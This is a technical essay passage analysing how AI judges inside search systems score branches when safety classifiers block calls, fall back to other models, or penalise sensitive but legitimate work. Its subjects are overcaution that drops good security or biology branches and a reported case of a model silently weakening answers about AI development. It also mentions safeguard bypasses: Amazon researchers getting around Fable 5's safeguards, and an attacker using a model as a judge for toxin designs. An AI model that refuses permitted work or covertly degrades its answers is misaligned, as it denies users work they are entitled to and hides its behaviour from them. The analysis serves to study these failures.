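Users of Claude's apps see a notice when the model changes. A search program normally reaches the model through the API, where no fallback happens unless the developer has set one up. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked call returns an ordinary success code, often with no content, and that a blocked item in a batch is marked "succeeded". A program that checks only for errors would miss the refusal. It would find no score in an empty reply and handle it however its programmer had chosen to handle unreadable output.

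The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web results, so a harmless branch could be blocked because of a document the developer attached to help the judge.

Grading instructions can cause refusals too. One classifier category covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, and Anthropic lists a "reasoning" field in structured output as a common trigger. Many judge prompts ask for something similar before the score. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the developer has to reword the prompt, for example by asking for a short explanation of the score.

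A fallback can also fail. If the substitute model is overloaded or over its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal, so a search that sends many sensitive branches at once could lose scores it would have received when demand was lower. The substitute may also refuse, because the Opus models have their own safeguards.

### Four branches and one missing score

Suppose the login-page search has four branches and keeps the best two. With no filter in the way, the judge would score them out of ten as follows:

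- A reads the login code by hand: 7
- B checks how the page handles session cookies: 6
- C writes the test program: 8
- D looks through old server logs: 4

The search would keep C and A. If a classifier blocks the call that would have scored C, the program could respond in several ways, which the table compares. The table also shows the result if the search keeps three branches instead of two, and the average score, which a tree search could pass back to the step all four branches share. The last two rows assume the substitute judge scores everything 3 points lower than the original.

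| What the program does | C's score | Best two | Best three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives all four scores | 8 | C, A | C, A, B | 6.25 |
| Drops C | none | A, B | A, B, D | 5.67 |
| Gives C zero | 0 | A, B | A, B, D | 4.25 |
| Gives C the average of the others | 5.67 | A, B | A, B, C | 5.67 |
| Sends only C to the substitute | 5 | A, B | A, B, C | 5.50 |
| Sends all four to the substitute | 5 | C, A | C, A, B | 3.25 |

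The table has no row for retrying with the same judge because Anthropic warns that this usually produces another refusal, and the program would then have to choose one of the other options. In biology the retry also costs money, since Anthropic charges for those refusals even when the model has written nothing.

Dropping C and giving it zero have the same effect if the search compares only these four branches. In a tree search, the zero also lowers the average for the step they share, from 6.25 to 4.25. The search would then visit that part of the tree less often, including A and B, which the judge rated well. The zero is also misleading in the program's records, where it looks as if the judge found C worthless.

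Leaving C without a score can also make a tree search use much of its budget on refusals. If the program doesn't count a blocked call as a visit, C keeps the priority of an untried step, and the search may keep returning to it.

A branch whose missing score is filled in with the average can never win outright in best-of-N, however good it is, because an average can't be higher than the highest score that went into it. It can survive a beam search that keeps enough branches, as C does when the search keeps three. A poor branch would benefit in the same way, since one that deserved a 2 would also get 5.67.

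Dropping missing scores or replacing them with averages works reasonably well when the gaps are random. Here they aren't, because the classifier blocks C for containing an exploit, and that exploit makes C the best way to find out whether the flaw is real.

If no verifier is available to test C, the search could carry it into the next round unscored, alongside the two branches it keeps. That takes extra computation, and the search would need to limit the number of unscored branches so that they didn't displace the scored ones.

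### Scores from two judges

When only C goes to the substitute, it loses even though both judges would rank it first. Its 5 comes from the stricter judge, while A's 7 and B's 6 come from the more generous one. If the substitute were the more generous judge, a weak branch could survive because a classifier had flagged it.

The 3-point difference is invented, and nobody appears to have measured how Opus 5's scores compare with Fable 5's. But judges differ in strictness, as they did in *HealthBench-Psych*, so mixing their scores in a search lets those differences affect the ranking.

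The order of scoring can also affect the result. Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic normally sends its later requests straight to the substitute for about an hour, if they also allow a fallback. Suppose the judge scores the branches in turn in a single conversation. In the order A, B, C, D, the scores are 7, 6, 5 and 1, so the search keeps A and B. If B and C swap places, B also goes to the substitute and gets 3, so the search keeps A and C. Scoring each branch in a separate conversation avoids this.

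A classifier can intervene while the judge is writing. If the program receives the output as a stream, the substitute model continues from the text already written, so one model may write most of a critique and another may give the score.

Because the API response includes the name of the model that answered, the program can record which judge produced each score. Whenever the substitute scores one of the four branches, the program could have it score all four. In the example this restores the right choice, but the average of 3.25 still can't be compared with averages from parts of the tree that the original judge scored.

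The developer could instead have both judges score a sample of branches and correct for the average difference. But the original judge can score only branches that the classifiers let through, so the correction assumes that the difference is the same for blocked branches. That is doubtful if the weaker model has less knowledge of exploits. If blocks are common, using the weaker judge throughout the search may work better than switching between the two.

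### Weakened answers without notice

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that, unlike a visible fallback, left no record. The developer Simon Willison reports that, under a policy in the model's system card, Anthropic would identify requests about developing frontier language models and make the answers less effective without notifying the user. After an outcry, an Anthropic spokesperson apologized and told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and its API now returns a named refusal category for them.

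No published test shows whether the hidden safeguard affected grading. If it did, a search over ways to train a language model could have received worse scores with no sign that anything was wrong. The rules for missing scores wouldn't have helped, because no score was missing. A developer could have detected the problem only by regularly giving the judge answers of known quality on the same subject and checking whether its scores changed.

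### Why Anthropic accepts false positives

Anthropic has strong reasons for accepting the loss of some legitimate work. According to its assessments, Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic also points out that harmful and beneficial biology can look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxins in snake venom. A skilled attacker can therefore present dangerous work as ordinary research.

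The argument rests on unequal costs. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

$$pH > (1-p)B$$

If H is 10,000 times B, blocking is better whenever p is above about 1 in 10,000. It can then make sense to block a request that is almost certainly innocent. The fallback reduces B because the user still gets an answer from a capable model, and this strengthens the case for blocking.

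A broad filter also limits the damage when someone gets around it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. Many bypass techniques unlock only one narrow behaviour, and a wide margin makes that behaviour more likely to be harmless. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people whose work has nothing to do with biology or security.

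The same reasoning applies to judges. An attacker could have an unguarded model produce a hundred toxin designs and ask Fable 5 to pick the best. If Fable 5 is better at biology, its scores would supply expertise that the other model lacks, even though Fable 5 wrote none of the designs. Exempting grading from the filters would give attackers an easy way around them.

The case for blocking is weaker when other models can provide the same help. In June, Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Every model Anthropic then tested could write the same kind of demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic still trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless coding and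 debugging. A test program for a company's own login page is much closer to this case than to designing a pathogen, so blocking it probably prevents little harm.

Even when a block is justified, the search doesn't have to lose a good branch. Anthropic advises developers to log refusals separately from errors and to set an alert for refusals that no fallback has answered. A developer who did this would know that C had no score because a filter had stopped the call, and could ask a security specialist to assess C.

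## What a small scoring bias does inside a search

Even if every call to the judge returns a score, a small persistent error in those scores can make a search discard its best branch. The evidence comes from route planning, puzzles and mathematics, not from sensitive subjects, but the error affects the search in the same way whatever its cause.

### Routes through fifty cities

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-CF*, tested whether scoring each branch many times makes pruning safe. They generated 24 route-planning problems with 50 cities each and computed the exact shortest round trip for each problem. At several points along each route, a small open model, Ministral-3-14B, scored eight candidates for the next city. The researchers knew which candidate lay on the shortest route, so they could check whether a search that kept only the top scorers would have kept it.

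Some decision points were spread evenly along the route. At others, the right next city was not the nearest, so a judge that simply favoured short hops would prefer the wrong city. The table shows how often pruning removed the right city when the researchers averaged 16 scores per candidate. The first row shows the rate expected from random choice.

| | Keep four of eight | Keep six of eight |
|---|---|---|
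| Random choice | 50% | 25% |
| Points spread evenly along the route | 52.1% | 24.0% |
| Points where the right city is not the nearest | 64.4% | 39.1% |

The judge did no better than chance at the evenly spread points and worse than chance at the others. Random noise alone can't push a judge below chance, so the judge must have consistently favored the wrong cities, probably the nearby ones.

Averaging didn't remove that preference. At the points where the nearest city was wrong, averaging 16 scores instead of using one narrowed the gap between the top-scoring city and the right city from 20.5 points to 12.3, but the right city's average rank stayed at 5.11 out of eight.

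The errors also added up along each route. Qian and colleagues inspected up to four of these harder points per problem. Keeping four candidates lost the right city at one or more of those points in all 24 problems, and keeping six did so in 23.

No developer would knowingly use a judge this weak, so we can infer little about a good judge from the percentages. But averaging would fail with any judge whose errors are consistent.

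A puzzle in the same paper illustrates how a small error loses a solution. In Game24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8, and the judge gives three possible first steps these average scores:

- 4 + 8 = 12, which leaves 7, 8 and 12: 82
- 8 ÷ 4 = 2, which leaves 2, 7 and 8: 80
- 8 ÷ 8 = 1, which leaves 1, 4 and 7: 76

Only the lowest-scoring step can succeed, since 7 − 1 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. A search that keeps only the two highest-scoring steps drops it and uses the rest of its budget on dead ends. The scores are invented, but they show that an error of a few points is enough to make a search discard the only step that can succeed.

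### How large a gap makes deletion safe

Qian and colleagues also worked out when a program can safely delete a branch despite a biased judge. Let μ be a branch's true value and Y a score that the judge gives it. They assume that the judge's average score is never more than L away from the truth:

$$|\mathbb{E}[Y] - \mu| \le L$$

Averaging more scores brings the result closer to the judge's own average, but that average can still be wrong by L. The program can be certain of deleting only an inferior branch if the true gap Δ between it and the best branch satisfies

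$$\Delta > 4L$$

The factor of four comes from allowing for the bias twice. The judge may score the better branch L too low and the worse one L too high, which shrinks the visible gap to Δ − 2L. Bias could also create a visible gap of up to 2L between two equally good branches, and the program can't distinguish the two cases. It can therefore rely on the gap only if Δ − 2L is more than 2L, so Δ must be more than 4L. With a finite number of scores, Δ has to be larger still to allow for the remaining noise.

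If the judge can be wrong by one point on a ten-point scale, the program can safely delete only branches that are more than four points worse than the best. If two branches truly differ by two points or less, bias could make their scores look identical whichever is better, and more scoring would not help. If they differ by between two and four points, the program may well rank them correctly, but a correct ranking is not guaranteed.

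A simulation of 20 branches with 5,000 scores each matched this prediction. The deletion rule removed every inferior branch when L was 15% of the true gap and none when L was 25% of it. It never removed the best branch. A program that follows the rule therefore stops pruning when the judge is badly biased, which is safe but takes more compute.

An overcautious judge is a slightly easier case because its errors only lower scores. Suppose it lowers a branch's score by between 0 and b, depending on how alarming the content looks. Adding b/2 to every score would leave the ranking unchanged and put every error within b/2 of the truth. L is then b/2, and the condition becomes Δ > 2b, so the true gap has to be more than twice the largest possible penalty.

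### Five rounds for the login-page branch

In the login-page search, suppose the branch with the test program is truly 1 unit better than its only rival. Each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the judge subtracts b from the security branch because it contains an exploit. The program averages n scores for each branch and keeps the higher. The security branch wins with probability

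$$P = \Phi\left((1-b)\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. The table gives the chance of winning one round and of surviving five independent rounds. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Penalty b | One score: one round | One score: five rounds | 16 scores: one round | 16 scores: five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 25% | 99.8% | 99% |
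| 0.5 | 64% | 11% | 92% | 66% |
| 1 | 50% | 3% | 50% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 0.6% | 8% | 0.0003% |

Without bias, noise eliminates the better branch three times out of four over five rounds, and averaging almost entirely fixes this. With a penalty of 0.5, averaging still helps a lot, but the search loses the better branch a third of the time even with it. This penalty just fails the safety condition, which requires the true gap to be more than twice the penalty, because the gap is 1.

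When the penalty equals the branch's true advantage, averaging doesn't change how often the branch wins. If the penalty is larger, averaging makes the branch win less often, because a single noisy score sometimes lets it win by luck and averaging 16 scores removes most of that luck. A developer who averages more scores to make them stable could therefore make an overcautious judge much more damaging.

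The five-round figures assume that the noise is independent in each round. A judge that mis-scores a branch in one round will often make the same error on its continuation, so the real chance of surviving five rounds is probably closer to the one-round figure. The size of b is also unknown, because the comparisons between judges and human users measured how often a judge picks a refusal, and that rate can't be converted into a penalty on substantive work.

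Extra rivals make survival harder. As *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) explains, the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. If there are m inferior rivals and the noise has standard deviation σ, luck raises the best rival's score by roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$$

For 15 rivals and a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives 2.3 units. It overstates the effect for small groups, and the exact average is about 1.7, which still exceeds the security branch's advantage of 1. Averaging 16 scores would cut the rivals' gain from luck to a quarter but leave b unchanged.

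Keeping several branches compensates for some of this, because the search then loses the good branch only if enough rivals outscore it. Consider a beam search that scores each of 16 branches once and keeps four, where the security branch's 15 rivals are all equally inferior to it. The security branch survives the first round about 61% of the time with no penalty and 42% with a penalty of 0.5, compared with 25% under random choice. Averaging 16 scores per branch raises its survival rate to 99.9% without the penalty and 89% with it.

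Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse the same kind of score, a true value plus a bounded bias and normal noise. They prove that the risk compounds with depth, so a small chance of error at each step can become a large chance of failure over a long chain of reasoning. A wider beam reduces the risk at each step but doesn't remove it. Generating more candidates can help or hurt, because it may add a workable branch but also adds unworkable ones that may score well by luck. If the model that writes the branches is weak, most of the extra candidates will be unworkable.

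Bias can also build up without any noise. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that writes a string of letters, choosing each one with probability proportional to the judge's score. The letters a and b are equally good, but the judge slightly overrates any string that has just gained an a. If it overrates them by 10%, the program picks a about 52% of the time instead of 50%. Over 20 letters, a string of only a's becomes 6.7 times as likely as an equally good string of only b's. In the same way, a judge that slightly marked down every step involving an exploit would make a long security branch much less likely to be chosen.

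The damage depends on how the penalty enters the scores. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the error doesn't grow with length if the judge's scores at every step are consistent with a single, slightly wrong scoring of the finished answer. A judge that penalized exploits in final answers, and whose earlier scores correctly predicted that penalty, would do less damage than one that penalized each alarming step separately.

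### When the penalty cancels

An equal penalty on every branch doesn't change the ranking, so a judge that refuses as indiscriminately as Kimi K2.6 did might do little harm. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that adding the same amount to every reward also changes nothing when a reward model learns from people's choices.

An overcautious judge is therefore most dangerous where sensitive and ordinary branches compete. In the login-page search, they compete when the system chooses between writing the test program and reading the code by hand. If it chooses the test program, the later choice between two ways of writing it is fairly safe because both versions contain an exploit. But in a beam search, branches from different parts of the tree compete in every round, so the penalty puts the test program at a disadvantage as long as any code-reading branch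 remains.

Even when all branches concern the same sensitive subject, the penalty doesn't cancel out if the judge reacts to details. If it penalizes a working exploit more than a vague description of an exploit for the same flaw, the search could select the vague description.

A shared penalty can still matter if the search drops everything below a fixed score. It can also matter if it pushes every exploit branch to the lowest possible score, because the scores then no longer distinguish good branches from bad ones and the search has to choose among them arbitrarily.

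### Beam search, tree search and best-of-N

Beam search gives a biased judge the most chances to do damage, probably most seriously in the early rounds. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, found that a process reward model's scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Early in the search, a security branch may contain little more than an alarming plan.

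With best-of-N, the branch in the worked example would go through one comparison instead of five, which would raise its chance of surviving a penalty of 0.5 from 11% to 64%.

Cinquin and colleagues compared the methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using one 7-billion-parameter model and one process reward model. The best version of best-of-N averaged 72.7% accuracy with eight answers. Beam search (about 72%) and Monte Carlo tree search (71.2%) were not significantly worse, but both used more computation. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring unfinished branch, scored below 50%. At least one of the eight independent answers was correct 79.8% of the time, so the reward model often failed to pick out an available correct answer.

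*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that best-of-N improved consistently as N grew on open-ended tasks, where a system is more likely to need a judge. Beam search also improved with a larger budget and usually beat a single direct answer, but it did worse than one when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the branches for one set of science questions.

Flawed scores can hurt best-of-N too. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a small Llama model to generate up to 512 answers to each question and a reward model to choose one. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. With so many candidates, the highest score often went to an odd answer that the reward model had misjudged.

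Their remedy subtracts points from answers that look unlike typical ones, and it kept accuracy on GSM8K at 81.1% with 512 answers. It could backfire in a search on a sensitive subject. If the developer defined "typical" using ordinary questions, a sound exploit program would look unusual and lose points on top of any penalty from the judge. The researchers tested only reasoning problems, so they did not check this.

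In Monte Carlo tree search, the selection rule determines how often the search returns to a penalized branch. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the exploration weight c is 1, and the judge gives the security branch 0.5 and its rival 0.7. If those averages stay fixed, the search still makes about 28 of its 128 visits to the security branch. A beam search that kept only one branch would have dropped the security branch after the first round.

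The effect of those 28 visits depends on how the search scores the end of each line. If it runs the test program and gives full marks when the program demonstrates the flaw, the branch's average rises and the search returns to it more often. If the same overcautious judge scores the result, each visit adds another low score, so more exploration doesn't correct the estimate.

### Why a final verifier comes too late

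A reliable verifier that checks a search's final answers can't recover a branch that a biased judge has discarded, because it can check only the answers it receives. If a beam search drops the security branch in the first round, the system never finishes writing the test program, and the verifier has nothing to run.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much this can worsen search results. They compared beam search with generating many independent solutions, using two 7-billion-parameter models on school and competition mathematics. They counted a problem as solved if any of the final solutions was correct, which is the score a perfect final verifier would achieve.

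Beam search did better with few solutions, and with only one it led by more than 20 percentage points in some settings. With 32 solutions, it was behind in every setting. On the MATH competition problems, it trailed by about 20 points when the scorer estimated the chance of eventual success and by nearly 30 when it scored the correctness of each step. Even a perfect verifier could not have closed those gaps, because the correct solutions were no longer among the candidates.

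The researchers then traced where failed searches went wrong. They tested whether a partial solution could still succeed by having the model complete it several times. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and problem set, the search had at least one workable partial solution at some step and then discarded all of them. A lucky completion may make a flawed partial solution count as workable, so the share could be somewhat too high. The models are also small and old by current standards.

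The gap between beam search and independent solutions was wider on problems unlike those in the scorer's training data. For problems of one difficulty level, the gap grew from 19.3 to 25.8 points when the researchers left that level out of the training. A general-purpose judge may have a similar problem with security or biology if its training included few good examples of such work.

The model may propose a pruned idea again elsewhere in the search, but a developer can't count on that. It is safer to finish some low-scoring branches and test them with the verifier before deciding what to drop.

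Another option is to let the search undo its choices. Rohatgi and colleagues designed a method that sometimes erases recent steps and tries again, which keeps errors in the intermediate scores from building up as the answer gets longer. In theory, it chooses finished answers in the right proportions even if those intermediate scores are imperfect. The scores of the finished answers must still be right, so the method works best with a verifier and protects less against bias if the biased judge also scores the final answer.

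### Pruning with less confidence

A search can rely less on a judge that may be wrong. Yu, Li and Wang tried choosing branches at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top-scoring ones. This raised the share of rounds in which the search kept a workable branch by about 2 to 12 percentage points, with the largest gains on problems unlike the training data. Under this method, a security branch that the judge had penalized would still have some chance of surviving each round.

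Joo and Klabjan instead keep branches that score well but differ from one another. They reason that a judge tends to make the same mistake about similar branches, so a search that keeps four near-copies relies entirely on one judgement. Their method improved on ordinary guided search by 17% to 35% on average and was the best tested in 14 of 16 settings. In the login-page search, it might keep the test program instead of a fourth variation on reading the code. A large enough penalty would still outweigh the benefit of being different.

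Qian and colleagues' own remedy, calibrated pruning, bases the decision to drop a branch on how far good branches tend to fall behind. For each combination of search method and task type, they first ran the search without the new pruning rule until they had 60 usable practice tasks. The judge scored every branch four times, and a checker later identified the branches that had led to a solution. At each decision point, the researchers recorded how many points the best successful branch was behind the leader. They took the largest gap from each task and used the 58th smallest of these 60 gaps as the threshold.

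In later searches, the program drops a branch only if it is further behind the leader than this threshold. In the Game24 example, any threshold of 6 points or more would save the winning step. On a new task of the same kind, if the original search would have found a workable branch to begin with, the threshold has at least a 95% chance of keeping one at every decision point that search would have reached. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover the new search, which prunes differently and so reaches different decision points. In practice, 97.5% of the Game24 runs and 99.8% of those on a block-stacking task kept a workable branch throughout.

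The researchers tested the rule on these two tasks and a tool-use benchmark, with five search methods. The rule reduced requests to the model by 6% to 9%. Performance rose by about 1 percentage point with the two smaller budgets and did not clearly change with the two larger ones.

The average combines two different uses of the calibrated rule. In ToolTree, the only one of the five methods that already kept a fixed number of top-scoring branches, the calibrated rule replaced the fixed one. Performance rose by 4.4 points on average, with gains of 9.1 points on block stacking and 7.1 on tool use and a loss of 3 on Game24. In the other four methods, the rule added a round of pruning, and their combined performance changed by between +0.3 and −0.9 points. Calibration is therefore more promising as a replacement for fixed pruning than as an addition to a search that prunes little.

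On a 100-point scale, 11 of the 15 thresholds were 30 points or higher. With Ministral-3-14B as the judge, some reached 90, so the program dropped almost nothing. Calibration protects good branches from a poor judge mainly by ignoring most of its low scores, which reduces the savings. When the researchers lowered the target from 95% to 90% with Ministral-3-14B, the program pruned more aggressively, and success on block stacking fell by 7.8 points at the largest budget.

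The threshold also applies only to the judge, search method and type of task used to set it. Practice tasks about slow page loading would not reveal a penalty on exploits. Mixing in a few security tasks might not help, because the 95% target is an average over all tasks. If security made up 5% of them, the search could lose the good branch in every security task and still meet the target. A developer would need to set a separate threshold using security tasks with known solutions, such as finding flaws deliberately planted in test systems. In biology, checking which branches led to a solution could require laboratory work.

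Calibrated pruning keeps a branch in the search but doesn't correct its score. The search may still explore the branch very little, and if the same judge picks the final answer, it applies the penalty again. Calibrated pruning would help the security branch most in a search that ends by running the test program.

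## Co-Scientist: safety checks kept apart from the ranking of ideas

A developer can also try to keep caution out of the scores by checking safety separately and asking the judge only about quality. Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes research hypotheses, largely follows this design. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* and test it in biomedicine, a field with plenty of dual-use work. Google DeepMind (2026) opened it to individual researchers in May.

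### From a research goal to a ranked list

A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and Co-Scientist turns it into a plan with criteria such as novelty and feasibility. Six specialised agents work on the goal while a Supervisor agent assigns the tasks. In the study, all of them ran on Gemini 2.0 models, each with different instructions.

The Generation agent writes hypotheses, for instance by searching the literature or simulating a debate between experts. The Reflection agent reviews them. It first does a quick review without web search and discards ideas that are flawed, already known or otherwise unsuitable. In a fuller review, it compares the rest with published research. In a third, it breaks each hypothesis into its assumptions and checks them one by one.

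The Ranking agent then runs a tournament, comparing two hypotheses at a time and choosing the better one. It simulates a debate of several turns for top-ranked hypotheses and makes a single quick comparison for the others. Each hypothesis starts with 1200 points on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, and gains or loses points with each match. Under the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis rated R_A beats one rated R_B with probability

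$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of matches.

The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or departing from the leading ones. The originals stay in the tournament, and the new versions must also pass review and compete. The Meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

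A hypothesis stays in the system after losing a match, whereas pruning would delete it. But the Ranking agent prioritizes new and top-ranked hypotheses, so a low-rated one gets fewer chances to raise its rating. In the published pseudocode, the Evolution agent works from the top five hypotheses, and the final overview for the scientist draws on the top ten.

### Two safety gates

The first gate checks the research goal and rejects it if it seems unsafe. The second checks each hypothesis, because a safe goal can still lead to a dangerous idea. If a hypothesis seems unsafe, the system keeps it out of the tournament, stops developing it and doesn't show it to the scientist. The system logs its activity and the reasoning behind its safety decisions, so an auditor could find the excluded hypothesis later. The Meta-review agent also monitors the overall direction of the research and can alert the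 user.

Google published the two tournament prompts, and neither lists safety as a criterion. The debate prompt asks about correctness, usefulness, detail, novelty and whether the idea is desirable to implement. Both prompts also have a space for criteria taken from the research plan. The published example is a plan for studying the causes of the nerve disease ALS, and its criteria don't mention safety.

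The separation is incomplete, though. The first review assesses correctness, quality and novelty, and includes a preliminary safety assessment. The tournament prompts include a review of each hypothesis, and the debate prompt uses the initial one. If that review describes an idea as acceptable but notes a dual-use concern, the Ranking agent will probably read the concern while choosing a winner. The simpler prompt includes an instruction to ignore numerical scores in the reviews, but not the comments.

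The pseudocode leaves out both gates, so it is also unclear whether the second gate is a separate call to the model or part of the first review. If it is part of the review, a cautious model could discard a sensitive hypothesis as flawed, and the log would not record a safety decision.

Even completely separating the safety checks from the ranking would only remove safety from the Ranking agent's instructions. The agent is a Gemini model with its own safety training, so it may still rank the less alarming of two ideas higher.

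### What the safety test covered

Gottweis and colleagues tested whether the first gate would reject dangerous research goals without blocking legitimate ones, using 1,200 adversarial goals on 40 topics and just over 2,000 safe goals. The system passed every check in this analysis, which they call preliminary.

If that means no errors at all, the 95% upper limit on each true error rate is about 3/n, where n is the number of independent trials. That gives upper limits of 0.15% for wrongly rejecting a safe goal and 0.25% for accepting a dangerous one. Those would be excellent results, given that several models in *RefusalBench* refused more than half of the benign prompts.

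But these limits apply only to goals like the ones in the test. The researchers used language models to produce the goals, and a model asked for safe examples may produce few that are close to the topics where mistakes are likely. The paper doesn't report how many of the safe goals were close to dangerous subjects. The researchers have not published the goals because they are sensitive, but will share them on request.

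The test also covered only the first gate. It didn't measure how often the second gate excludes sound hypotheses, or whether the Ranking agent marks down sensitive hypotheses that have passed both gates. Gottweis and colleagues recommend testing every component of such a system independently, including its internal checks.

One Co-Scientist case study offers some reassurance that its judge does not strongly penalize sensitive subjects. Microbiologists asked the system how certain mobile pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance, spread between bacterial species. The top-ranked hypothesis, that the DNA interacts with the tails of different viruses to reach new hosts, matched the group's own unpublished discovery. But the competing hypotheses answered the same question, so any penalty for the subject would largely have cancelled out.

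### A penalty inside the tournament

If the Ranking agent's caution made a sensitive hypothesis win only 40% of its matches against equally good ordinary hypotheses, its Elo rating would settle about 70 points below theirs. More matches would not close the gap, which could easily keep the hypothesis out of the top five in a close tournament.

The Ranking agent tends to pair similar hypotheses, which would hide part of this effect. When two sensitive hypotheses are compared, the penalty affects both, and one still wins. If sensitive hypotheses were compared only with each other, their average rating would stay at 1200.

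However, if the debates often end with an objection about risk, the Meta-review agent may report it as a common weakness in its feedback, and the Generation agent may then propose fewer sensitive ideas in later rounds. The objection would at least appear in the Meta-review summary, where a developer could notice it.

There is good evidence that the ratings generally track quality. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. A modest penalty on a few sensitive topics would hardly change that average.

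The researchers did test for one bias by presenting pairs of hypotheses in both orders. With the simple prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured whichever hypothesis came second, and the debate prompt almost eliminated this bias. A debate might also reduce a penalty for sensitive subjects by making the model argue about the merits, or it might give the model more opportunities to raise concerns.

Google hasn't released Co-Scientist's code, but outside researchers could test whether its ranking penalizes sensitive hypotheses by running the published prompts on pairs of equally good hypotheses, one sensitive and one ordinary. About 200 independent pairs would probably be enough to detect a 40% win rate for the sensitive hypotheses, instead of the 50% expected if there were no penalty.

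### Lenient judges can still be biased

Other research suggests that model judges are too generous towards scientific work, which seems to make an overcautious judge less likely. The largest study is a survey, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses from the papers' background and research questions. Each paper's authors received five of these hypotheses to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing they would be to adopt them. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

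The models seldom proposed null hypotheses, such as a treatment having no effect. This finding concerns the ideas models write, and it doesn't mean they approve of everything they judge.

In a separate part of the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research judged the same hypotheses on the scientists' nine-point scale. Their scores clustered in the upper middle and were rarely very high or very low. When the researchers encouraged the models to use the extremes, the standard deviation rose by only 0.33 points. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure.

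The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, also has a lenient judge. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compared the system's automated reviewer with conference decisions and found that it accepted 45% to 52% of the papers the conference had rejected. The corresponding figure for human reviewers, from an earlier experiment at another conference, was 17%.

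But a search depends on how candidates compare, and a judge can score all of them generously while still favouring some. Suppose scientists would give a strong hypothesis about a toxin 7 out of 9 and a weak one about an ordinary enzyme 4. A lenient judge might give them 7 and 6.6. If it then takes half a point off the first because it concerns a toxin, the weaker hypothesis wins by 6.6 to 6.5, even though the judge's average is still about a point higher than the scientists'.

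The example also shows that bunched scores are a problem, because a very small penalty can reverse the order of good and bad ideas that score almost the same. Bao and colleagues report the judges' results only for the whole dataset, so those results would not show any difference between sensitive and ordinary topics.

Co-Scientist probably benefits from comparing hypotheses directly. When Bao and colleagues had the judges score each hypothesis separately, the scores correctly predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist preferred 30% to 55% of the time, depending on the judge and the measure. The lowest figures probably reflect tied scores. When the judges compared the two hypotheses directly, they were right 53% to 61% of the time, although their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question. For comparison, two conference reviewers agree about which of two papers is better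 61% of the time.

General reward models did about as well as guessing. The Skywork model that did well on RewardBench 2's safety items agreed with the scientists on 50% to 53% of pairs.

The scientists are an imperfect standard too. They were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for quality ratings. A test for overcaution would be more convincing if it used specialists who had no stake in the hypotheses.

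### A gate or a combined score

The alternative to Co-Scientist's design is a single judge that considers safety and quality together. A simple version subtracts a penalty for risk:

$$S = Q - \lambda R$$

Here Q is the quality of the idea, R is its risk, and λ is the weight given to risk. A judge prompted to consider both quality and risk does something similar, but nobody has chosen λ, and it may vary from one idea to the next.

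The table compares three designs on four hypotheses from an imagined search for ways to block a cobra toxin. The numbers are invented. The gate excludes any idea with a risk above 5, and the combined score uses λ = 1. In the last column, the judge subtracts half the risk from the score of an idea that has passed the gate, although its instructions don't call for this.

| Hypothesis | Quality | Risk | Gate, then quality only | Combined score | Gate, then a cautious judge |
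|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen existing antibodies | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Predict how an antibody would bind | 8 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
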